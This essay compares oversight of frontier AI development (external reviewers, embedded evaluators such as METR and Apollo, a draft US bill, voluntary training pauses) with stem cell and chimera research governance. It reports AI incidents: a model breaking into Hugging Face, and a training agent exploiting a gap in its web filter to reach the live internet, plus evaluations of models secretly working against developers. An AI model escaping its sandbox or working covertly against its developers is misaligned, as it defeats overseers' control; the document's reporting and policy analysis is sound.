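A company's internal review board looks most like an ESCRO committee, since the institution that wants to do the work also employs the people who review it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The reviewers' dependence on their employer matters more in an AI company than in a university, because a frontier developer has only a few important models, and refusing one could cost it much of its future income.

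Anthropic has some protections against this. At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. None of these measures gives a vote to anyone outside the company, although even the ISSCR's fairly loose rules for committees require an outside vote.

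### The reviewers in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's conflict rules for external reviewers are stricter than the ISSCR's. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic must avoid teams whose success depends entirely on it and similar companies, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

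Anthropic may withhold parts of a Risk Report from the reviewers only when it must do so to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers then publish their view of the evidence and reasoning, and judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

But the external reviewers do this after Anthropic's leaders have approved the report. The leaders send the approved report to the board and the trust, and the reviewers receive it within a week. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their verdict may come out 37 days after the board first saw the report. The company wants to move towards completing the outside review before the board's, but has not promised to.

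When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, it read five non-public passages and a draft of the company's internal review. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) published its opinion that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. A stem cell committee with the same opinion of a protocol would have sent it back and delayed the experiment, whereas METR could only tell the public.

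Publicity still has some force, since a company that wants people to trust it will want to avoid a review like that one. Anthropic describes the whole practice as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

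The best argument for overseeing AI during development comes from an evaluator, Apollo Research. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test a model shortly before its public release. Such a test could not have prevented OpenAI's model from breaking into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testing the model alone can't reveal. An embedded team can watch the work as it happens, as a stem cell committee is supposed to.

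Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving this access to METR. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that METR has six people in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive details.

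OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised, because each organisation gets only the access its assessment needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

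Under Apollo's terms, its staff can talk to OpenAI's researchers, but can publish what they learn that way only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

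The evaluators' other roles could also affect their independence. Goodfire, another of the four, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

### What METR saw and what readers saw

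METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is the clearest example so far that an embedded team can learn a lot but pass on little of it. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report, but METR had the right to disclose the removal and to say whether a finding depended on the missing evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

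The redactions therefore limited what the public could see more than what METR could see. This matters more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. Readers can't check whether they would have weighed it differently, so they have to trust a small team's judgement as well as its honesty.

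Anthropic's redactions mattered less in an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR (2025) reviewed that report and found that, on balance, the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions.

Stem cell committees suggest a partial solution for evidence that has to stay secret. Their community members read the same protocol as the scientists, even if the public never does. An AI company could likewise show unredacted evidence to a few outsiders who are not AI specialists, under the same duty of confidentiality. At least 200 Anthropic employees can read the complete Risk Report, but the reviewers are the only outsiders to whom the policy guarantees access.

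### Evaluators without a licence

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers and their models periodically. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

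The evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet any official standard. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) contrasts this with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July that would set such requirements. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

Medical research has already had this problem. American companies that test treatments on people can pay a commercial board to review the ethics of a trial. In 2009 congressional investigators revealed that they had sent three such boards a proposal to test a surgical gel that did not exist. Two boards rejected it and the third approved it. If every board had the same two-in-three chance of rejecting a bad proposal, a company that tried three would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one approval.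 The ban on payment for results would not prevent this, because a company could choose an evaluator known to be lenient.

An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack, would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. If the assessment took as long as METR's eleven weeks, a danger found in the first week might not have to be reported until the twelfth. The requirement would cover only risks of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

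Even then, neither the evaluator nor the department could stop the model. The department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to either of them. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Hashim reports the objection that nothing requires it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. An AI developer could therefore go ahead unless the government proved its case, whereas a British scientist has to justify an embryo experiment and get a licence before starting it.

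A hostile government could use a licensing power to punish a company it disliked, which is a reasonable argument for involving a court. But courts can protect companies without making every decision themselves. If the HFEA turns down a scientist, she can appeal and eventually go to court, and her embryos stay frozen in the meantime.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law because some of its ideas were too new to put into legislative language. His statement is quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. Hashim also thinks the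 draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape control.

### A question that does not transfer well

If Congress created a body that could refuse a training run, the body could ask most of a stem cell committee's questions, such as whether the team is competent and where it will stop to check its results. But it would have difficulty asking whether a less sensitive method would work. A biologist wants to learn something, so a committee can ask whether she could learn it from a mouse. A company that trains a frontier model usually wants the most capable model it can sell, so a less capable model wouldn't meet its goal.

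For some AI projects, such as a study of how models learn to deceive, a reviewer can still ask whether a small model would show the same behavior. For commercial projects, the reviewer would have to ask whether the benefits justify the risk, which is a much more political question. That is an argument for giving the decision to a public body like the HFEA rather than a committee of specialists.

### Are there enough independent experts?

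Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR's staff had to be as independent as financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

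The objection about authority seems right, and choosing better committee members would not fix it. The objection about social ties is less decisive, because embryologists also review the work of people they meet at conferences and may have trained with, and the ISSCR asks only that some of the reviewers have no direct part in the project. Financial interests are a bigger difference. An embryologist on a committee rarely has a financial stake in the experiment, while many people who understand frontier AI hold stock in a developer or could earn a fortune by joining one.

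A public body could reduce this problem by separating advice from decisions. The HFEA consults embryologists, but people from outside the field make up at least half of its members. Warnock's committee similarly had Anne McLaren teach it embryology. AI experts with ties to a company could explain the evidence in the same way, and people without such ties would make the decision.

The law could also restrict where reviewers work next. Amodei's comparison with banks is useful because American law bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave, from taking a job at a bank they examined. Bank supervisors also work for the public and have legal powers, whereas Anthropic's evaluators have only the access the company chose to give them.

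### Can a review keep up?

Reviews are slow compared with AI development. The HFEA took more than four months to review Niakan's application, and a company might produce a generation of models in about that time. METR's review of Anthropic's August report covered models from 15 July and came out 113 days later, on 5 November.

How much this matters depends on who has to wait. An experiment can't start until the stem cell committee approves it, so if the committee is slow, the researcher loses time but nobody is exposed to the risk. Anthropic, however, goes on using its models while it waits for METR. If a developer needed approval before each stage, a review could not arrive too late, however slow it was. The delay could be very expensive, and the developer would have a good reason to supply the evidence quickly.

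Reviewers could also approve more than one model at a time. An HFEA licence covers a research project for up to three years, so scientists do not have to apply again for each embryo. Three years would be far too long for AI, but a reviewer could approve a series of training runs up to an agreed size, with testing at fixed points. An embedded team would also be faster than a new one because it would already know the company's systems.

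The waiting period that Amodei wants in law would give reviewers some of the time they need. METR's study at Anthropic ran for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, so it would have fitted into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Anthropic's present wait is 14 days. A larger team could work faster, though not in proportion to its size. The study took about 28 person-weeks, and ten people could finish that much work in under three weeks only if they could divide it perfectly and Anthropic's staff could answer all their questions at once.

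## Why did researchers keep to the limits, and where did the limits fail?

A committee's refusal matters only if the scientist has a reason to obey it. In embryo and chimera research, that reason may be criminal law, public money, access to journals, standing among colleagues, or the need for materials that are hard to get. Different reasons matter to different researchers, and the limits failed when they relied on one that a researcher could ignore.

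### Five reasons to obey

Criminal law applies to the most people. In Britain, anyone who keeps a human embryo past the 14-day limit can go to prison for up to ten years, no matter who paid for the work.

A public funder can only withhold money, so its limits matter most to scientists with no other source of funding. Neither Canada nor the United States has a national law against putting human cells into an animal embryo. But Canada's main research funders prohibit it, and according to *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras* this effectively blocks the research. In the United States, a similar refusal to fund the work stopped much less of it, because scientists there can also turn to foundations, states and rich donors.

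Journals can refuse to publish work that broke the rules, and the ISSCR asks editors to require authors to state that they followed its guidelines or equivalent ones. An academic gains little from an experiment that no journal will publish, but a company with a product to sell can do without publishing. Colleagues can also shun a rule-breaker, but only after they find out.

A shortage of materials can stop an experiment before it starts. Human embryos come from fertility patients who donate them through a clinic, and a British clinic may pass them only to a licensed project. So a researcher would need other people's help to break the 14-day rule. Stem cells are much easier to get, because they multiply in a dish.

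The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, controls which embryonic stem cell lines its grantees may use and lists 503 as approved. In January 2026 it stopped reviewing new lines while it considers whether other cells could replace embryonic stem cells (NIH, 2026). This will probably not slow chimera research much, because the approved lines remain eligible and NIH had approved no new ones since December 2023.

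### Who is bound in each country

| Country | Main source of compliance | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Criminal law, with licences from the HFEA or the Home Office | Everyone, whoever pays |
| US | Conditions on federal grants, plus institutions' own committees | Mostly people spending federal money; others if their institution insists |
| Japan | A law of 2000 and the education ministry's guidelines under it | Anyone who makes or receives a chimeric embryo |
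| China until 2021 | Ministry guidelines from 2003, with no criminal penalties of their own | All researchers on paper; in practice, those whose employers enforced them |
| China since 2021 | The same kind of guidelines, plus a crime of implanting gene-edited or cloned embryos | Everyone, for that act |

Lack of money can stop research that the law permits. The HFEA has three times approved making hybrid embryos from human cells and animal eggs with their nuclei removed, and British scientists made the first in 2008. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity, reports that funding has been hard to get since then. By 2008 scientists had also learned to reprogram adult cells, which made the hybrids less useful, so the funders' reluctance may have had little to do with ethics.

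### The American halt of 2015

American policy on chimeras had changed several times before 2015. In August 2000, under President Clinton, NIH refused to fund research that combined human pluripotent stem cells with an animal embryo. The Bush administration revoked that rule in November 2001, and its own stem cell policy did not mention chimeras, as FactCheck.org found in *The Facts on Human-Animal Chimeras*. In 2006, Bush asked Congress to ban human-animal hybrids, but Congress did not pass a ban.

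Under President Obama, NIH issued new guidelines in July 2009 that let scientists apply for federal money to put human pluripotent cells into the early embryos of mice or pigs. But NIH would not pay for putting such cells into the blastocysts of monkeys or apes, or for breeding animals in which the cells might have formed eggs or sperm.

On 23 September 2015, NIH (2015) announced that, effective that day, it would fund no new research that put human pluripotent cells into the embryo of any vertebrate before gastrulation, the stage when its cells form layers. NIH said it would hold applications that had already passed review, leave the rest unreviewed, and deal with existing grants case by case. According to Scientific American, Carrie Wolinetz, NIH's associate director for science policy, later said that the agency had wanted "to take a deep breath and pause", and that ongoing projects kept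 their funding.

NIH worried that human cells might spread beyond the intended organ and affect an animal's cognition. But its halt did not cover transplanting human brain cells into newborn mice, an omission that the bioethicist Insoo Hyun found puzzling in *What’s Wrong with Human/Nonhuman Chimera Research?*. He thought the plan to grow human organs in pigs and sheep had triggered the halt.

A group of scientists that included Sean Wu and Irving Weissman of Stanford objected strongly to the funding halt in a letter published in *Science* on 6 November, the day NIH held a workshop on chimera research. In Stanford Medicine's *Researchers urge lifting of NIH funding restrictions on chimeric* (2015), Wu said that the halt "casts a shadow of negativity" over all chimera experiments, even those without human cells. If Wu was right, a funder's refusal also damages a field's reputation, and so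 affects people who never wanted the funder's money.

### The proposal of 2016

In August 2016 NIH proposed to replace the halt with a steering committee. NIH's *Next Steps on Research Using Animal Embryos Containing Human Cells* describes two kinds of research that the committee would consider:

- putting human pluripotent cells into animal embryos up to the end of gastrulation, except that primate embryos would be eligible only after the blastocyst stage
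- putting human cells into older mammals, other than rodents, if the cells might make up much of the brain or substantially change how it works

NIH also wanted to widen both of its 2009 restrictions. The bar on primate blastocysts would extend to earlier primate embryos, and the bar on breeding would cover animals with any human cells that might form eggs or sperm, not just pluripotent ones.

The committee would have acted late in the process and could not have refused a project. Ordinary reviewers would first score an application for scientific merit. If the score was good enough for funding, the scientist would then answer questions about the human cells, the animal, the likely effects on its behaviour and the plan for pausing to check results. The committee would advise the director of the relevant NIH institute, who would decide.

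Only government employees could sit on the committee NIH proposed to oversee chimera research across the country, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions on Chimera Proposal*. The bioethicist Carolyn Neuhaus supported the plan but objected to this restriction, because American animal research committees must include a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. She argued that the national committee should have to explain itself to such people too.

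The public had a month to comment and sent more than 21,000 responses. Wolinetz hoped to have a final policy by January 2017. NIH missed that date, and late in 2017 a spokesperson could not tell FactCheck.org when the policy would come. In June 2021 NIH told reporters that the pause was still in force. It seems never to have issued the final policy. If so, a pause that it hoped to end after 16 months has lasted more than ten years.

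Politics probably explains part of the delay. Lifting the halt would have publicly linked NIH to part-human animals, which MIT Technology Review's *NIH Plans to Lift Funding Ban on Human-Animal Hybrids* described as a possible "political bombshell". NIH had little to lose by keeping the halt in place, because others were funding the research.

### What the halt stopped

PET, citing *Science*, reported that NIH had received no applications for the pig and sheep research that the halt affected. Researchers were already doing that work with other funding. By January 2016, several dozen sows and ewes in the United States were carrying fetuses that might contain human cells, in experiments by teams at the Salk Institute and Stanford. According to Neuhaus, California's stem cell agency and other institutions also continued to review and fund research on chimeric rats and mice. The Salk team published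 its large experiment on pigs in January 2017, sixteen months into the halt.

So the halt did not stop the experiments that seem to have prompted it, though it may have stopped others. Laboratories that put human cells into mouse embryos to test what the cells can become often depend on NIH grants, and nobody knows how many proposals, if any, the halt discouraged. The May 2021 review *Running the full human developmental clock in interspecies chimeras using alternative human* still listed the halt among the rules that prevented meaningful progress in the United States. Researchers who want federal money have an interest in saying so, but the complaint is plausible for a small laboratory without a wealthy backer.

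The halt succeeded completely if NIH only wanted to avoid spending taxpayers' money on the research before it had a policy, but if the aim was to give society time to decide whether the experiments should happen, it failed, because they went ahead in the meantime.

### Japan relaxes its rules

Japan loosened its rules while the American halt continued. Its 2001 guidelines had let scientists make chimeric embryos only for basic research on organs for transplant. Scientists had to stop at the primitive streak or 14 days, and could not transfer the embryos to any uterus. *Ethical acceptability of research on human-animal chimeric embryos* traces the ban on transfer to a resolution of Japan's parliament, which wanted the ban to last as long as such transfers might threaten human dignity.

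On 1 March 2019 the education ministry (MEXT) removed all three restrictions. Its *Guidelines on the Handling of Specified Embryos* (2019) set no limit on how many days chimeric embryos may be grown, and allow scientists to transfer them to an animal's uterus and bring them to birth. Scientists must show that they cannot obtain the knowledge without such embryos, consult an ethics board and notify the minister. The guidelines still forbid putting a chimeric embryo in a woman, using human eggs or sperm grown with one for fertilisation, or mating any animal born from one. For now they also forbid importing or exporting the embryos, which makes it harder to use another country's laboratory for part of an experiment.

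*The new Japanese regulation on human/non-human chimeras* (Raposo, 2021) explains that the ministry had concluded that animals with some human brain cells were very unlikely to acquire human brain functions. Raposo, a law professor, would allow the research under strict scrutiny but thinks too little is known about how many human cells would change an animal's abilities. *Bioethicists Concerned over Japan's Chimera Embryo Regulations* (Zimmer) reports that some bioethicists worried the ministry had given too little weight to public concerns. The new rules still bar surgeons from transplanting organs from these animals into people, according to CiRA, Kyoto University's stem cell institute.

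The first approval went to Hiromitsu Nakauchi, who planned to grow human cells in mouse and rat embryos and transfer them to surrogate animals. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Japan Approves First Human-Animal Embryo Experiments* notes that he leads teams at both the University of Tokyo and Stanford. A scientist with teams in two countries can do each experiment in whichever one allows it or will pay for it. Nakauchi could already transfer chimeric embryos in California, and from 2019 he could also do so in Tokyo, though in neither place with NIH money.

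Japan's old rules were much stricter than America's, and there is little sign that scientists in Japan broke them. The rules applied to everyone, so scientists could not avoid them by using private money. They could leave the country or try to get the rules changed, and the government did change them.

### Monkey embryos in Kunming

The human-monkey embryos of 2021 are the clearest example of chimera research that crossed a national border. Salk Institute scientists took part, but the work on the embryos took place in Kunming, China. NIH would not have paid for it in the United States, because its 2009 guidelines excluded primate blastocysts.

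The Spanish newspaper *El País* reported in 2019 that the team was working in China to avoid legal problems. The team probably also chose China because Kunming has a large primate research centre and macaques are expensive and hard to get elsewhere. American federal law did not forbid the experiment, so a team with private money and enough monkeys could have done it in California.

The scientists therefore did not break the American limit. They took ethical advice first and published the results in *Cell*, a leading journal. Their reputations suffered little, because most of their colleagues did not think they had done anything wrong. Scientists use journals and reputations to enforce the norms they already hold, so these could not have enforced a stricter limit that only the funder and some members of the public wanted.

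Members of Congress tried to pass a law instead. In May 2021 three Republican senators proposed an amendment to ban certain chimeras, but the Senate rejected it 49 to 48, according to The Washington Times (2021). James Lankford, one of the three, distinguished putting human cells into a mouse for cancer research from trying to create life. Patty Murray, a Democrat, called efforts like the amendment ideological attacks on medical research. Similar bills had failed in 2005 and 2016. The latest, U.S. Congress' *Human-Animal Chimera Prohibition Act of 2025* (2025), went to a House committee in March of that year.

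### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells, because the girls' father carried the virus. The girls did not need the edit, because clinics can already keep a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. Editing an embryo can also cause unintended changes that the child may pass on to their own children. A third edited child was born in 2019.

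This broke a norm closely related to the limits on chimera research. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 had declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Chinese ministry rules from 2003 also prohibited it but set no criminal penalty.

Almost every safeguard short of criminal law was in place, and He Jiankui got past all of them. Investigators in Guangdong province found that he had raised his own money, forged an ethics approval and deliberately avoided supervision. He therefore did not need a public grant, and he did not depend on embryos donated for research because he obtained them from couples who wanted children. Several American scientists knew of his plans or of the pregnancy. Some advised him against going ahead, but none stopped him or made it public. In 2021 an expert committee of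 the World Health Organization recommended creating a way for people to report such experiments.

The threat to his reputation didn't deter him either, apparently because he expected the experiment to make him famous. He announced it in YouTube videos and told a summit in Hong Kong days later that he felt proud. A scientist who expects admiration for being first has a reason to break a norm, and secrecy keeps others from objecting until it is too late. Nearly everyone quickly condemned the experiment, but the twins had already been born. His university dismissed him, and no leading journal published his results.

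In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court convicted them of practising medicine illegally, because implanting an edited embryo was not yet a specific crime in China. It became one in March 2021, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases. In 2024 new ethical guidelines confirmed that clinical research on editing embryos, eggs or sperm was prohibited.

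No one else has announced the birth of a gene-edited baby since 2019. He Jiankui's prison sentence may have helped, but so may the universal condemnation and the poor quality of the edits, and one case isn't enough to tell which of these mattered. The punishment did little to keep him out of science, since he set up a new laboratory in Beijing after his release in 2022.

The two cases call for different remedies. The monkey experiment was open, reviewed and legal, so preventing it would have required a stricter rule and agreement between countries. He Jiankui's experiment already broke the rules, and someone would have needed the power to inspect his work and a duty to act on what they found.

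### Rules that follow the money

A funding rule can cover more research than the 2015 halt did. NIH's stem cell guidelines apply only to research paid for with NIH funds, so a university with millions of dollars in federal grants can still do the excluded experiment with a donor's money. NIH's safety rules for genetic engineering, however, cover all such work at any institution that accepts NIH grants for some of it. If NIH had applied its chimera policy in the same way, it could have stopped the pig experiments at Salk and Stanford, although a company with no grants could still have done them.

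Congress has also used a budget to bind private companies. Since late 2015 it has barred the Food and Drug Administration from spending money to consider any trial that would start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. No one may legally run such a trial without the agency's permission, so the restriction applies even to a company that never asks for public money. NIH's funding limits, by contrast, bind only those who want its grants.

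The newest American policy on dangerous biology still relies mainly on restricting grants. In July 2026 the government prohibited federal support for research that could make pathogens much more dangerous, and for research in countries of concern, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The second prohibition should keep grantees from moving federally funded work to those countries. It would not have affected the experiment in Kunming if the team used no federal money there.

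Governments keep using funding rules because these are quick to impose. NIH imposed its halt in a single notice, while Congress has debated chimera bills for two decades without passing one. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a funding agency can usefully fill a gap before lawmakers act, as NIH did with early genetic engineering. But it argues that later rules should cover all scientists and come from a body that does not also pay for the research. Its review of several American systems of research oversight found that many bound only people with government grants and left much of the private sector with only voluntary commitments.

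## Would AI developers keep to such limits while competing?

The two teams that grew human embryos almost to the 14-day limit in 2016 lost little by stopping. Neither had a product to sell, and one team's embryos no longer looked normal anyway. Rival laboratories respected the same limit, so none was likely to get ahead by continuing to day 15. An AI company that stops training may lose revenue, staff and its lead to competitors that continue.

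### What a pause would cost

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*). The company has also committed to nearly $900 billion of spending, which would take all of its revenue for 13 years at that quarter's rate. It therefore has to keep growing quickly to pay for what it has ordered. Its growth slowed that quarter and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At the time, it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a reported valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

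OpenAI is also under pressure, but because it has fallen behind. In the second quarter it took in $6.7 billion and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, written for the Chinese business news site Yicai, that some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed that it was growing so much more slowly than Anthropic. They heard this at about the time OpenAI announced its first training pause.

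These figures overstate the cost of a short pause, because a company that stops training can keep selling its existing models and use the idle chips to serve customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Anthropic also has plenty of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock market filing, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised.

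Losing its position would probably hurt a company more than losing a few weeks' growth. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay could use up almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also tells investors in its filing, on Mowshowitz's reading, that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, which many proposed limits are meant to slow.

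### Would they stop if the others did?

The heads of the leading companies say they would like to slow down together. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards and that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. The next month he told staff that OpenAI might try to arrange a voluntary pause with its rivals. Whether such a pause could last depends on what each company would do if it trusted the others to stop.

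Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to stop or continue, and each outcome has a made-up value. If both stop, each gets 10. If both continue, each gets 4. A company that stops alone gets 0, and a company that continues alone gets 7, because it wins the market but bears more of the risk of a catastrophe. If a company thinks its rival will stop with probability *p*, then stopping is worth 10*p* on average and continuing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Stopping is better when *p* is more than 4/7, or about 57%. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company prefers to stop if the other does, so good enough evidence that the other will stop may be all they need.

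If the value of continuing alone rises from 7 to 12, each company does better by continuing whatever its rival does, even though both would still prefer stopping together to racing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which evidence doesn't help and somebody has to punish the company that continues.

We can't tell from public statements which of these games the companies are in, since a company that hoped to continue alone would also call for everyone to stop. Even in the assurance game, stopping becomes riskier with more players if one company that continues is enough to spoil the agreement. If each of five rivals is 90% likely to stop and they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is 59%, barely above the 57% needed in the example. With ten rivals, it falls to 35%.

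### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy is the best test so far of a competitor's unilateral promise to stop. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic had expected later levels to require defences it could build only with governments' help.

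In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment. It cited the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a threshold, an American political climate hostile to regulation, and the need for safeguards that no company could provide by itself. Its example of such a safeguard was RAND's highest security level for model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers and which RAND called "currently not possible". Anthropic could have nominally kept the promise by defining the later safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent. That is to its credit, since quietly weakening the promise would have attracted less criticism.

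The company's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage from the policy. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

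This argument has some merit. If Anthropic stopped for a year and its rivals didn't, the most capable models in the world would come from companies it considers less careful. But any company that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and most of them probably do think that of themselves. If they all act on it, nobody stops. The argument also assumes that a careful company at the frontier improves its rivals' behaviour more than it speeds them up. Amodei calls the improvement a "Race to the Top" and admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race on safety and a race on capabilities at once, which is not worth doing if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate.

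Critics also object that when Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, it did not say that the promise depended on competitors doing the same. Anthropic already had well-funded rivals in 2023, so competition was no surprise. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", cited the removal of the commitment as one of its reasons.

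Anthropic's promise to pause had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed for looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. The October 2024 version added a footnote saying that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the government to regulate. A careful reader could have known that competition might weaken the promise, but most people heard only that Anthropic would pause, and the company benefited from that belief.

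Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, whose sailors tied him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. His plan worked because he couldn't free himself. Anthropic's chief executive and board, however, could change the company's limits, and according to Slashdot they approved the new policy unanimously. The British embryologists who grew embryos to day 13 couldn't change their own limit, because only Parliament had that power.

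The new policy commits Anthropic to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts. This guards against Anthropic becoming the least safe developer, but it requires very little if all of them are careless. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it is clearly ahead, but it will rarely be sure of its lead when rivals are a few months apart. Much of the rest of its safety plan is now a set of public goals that the company grades itself on and says are not "hard commitments".

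### Three pauses in 2026

After all this, the companies did stop some of their work in 2026, and no law required them to.

| Pause | Stated reason | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that Astra had Critical cyber abilities | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the live internet | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October, about a week and a half after the incident |
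| Anthropic, November | A higher standard for security and alignment, with no incident behind it | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

OpenAI used the August pause to improve its monitoring. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that the company now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour by a model. According to 刘, Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect only later releases. The company was therefore not giving up any immediate sales.

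The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. An AI agent was practising web searches on a stored copy of the internet when it found a gap in the filter on which web addresses it could reach, and used it to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed both that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. It stopped that run, then extended the halt to its other most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested for further gaps by attacking its own system, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI has since removed live internet access from its frontier training, and it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

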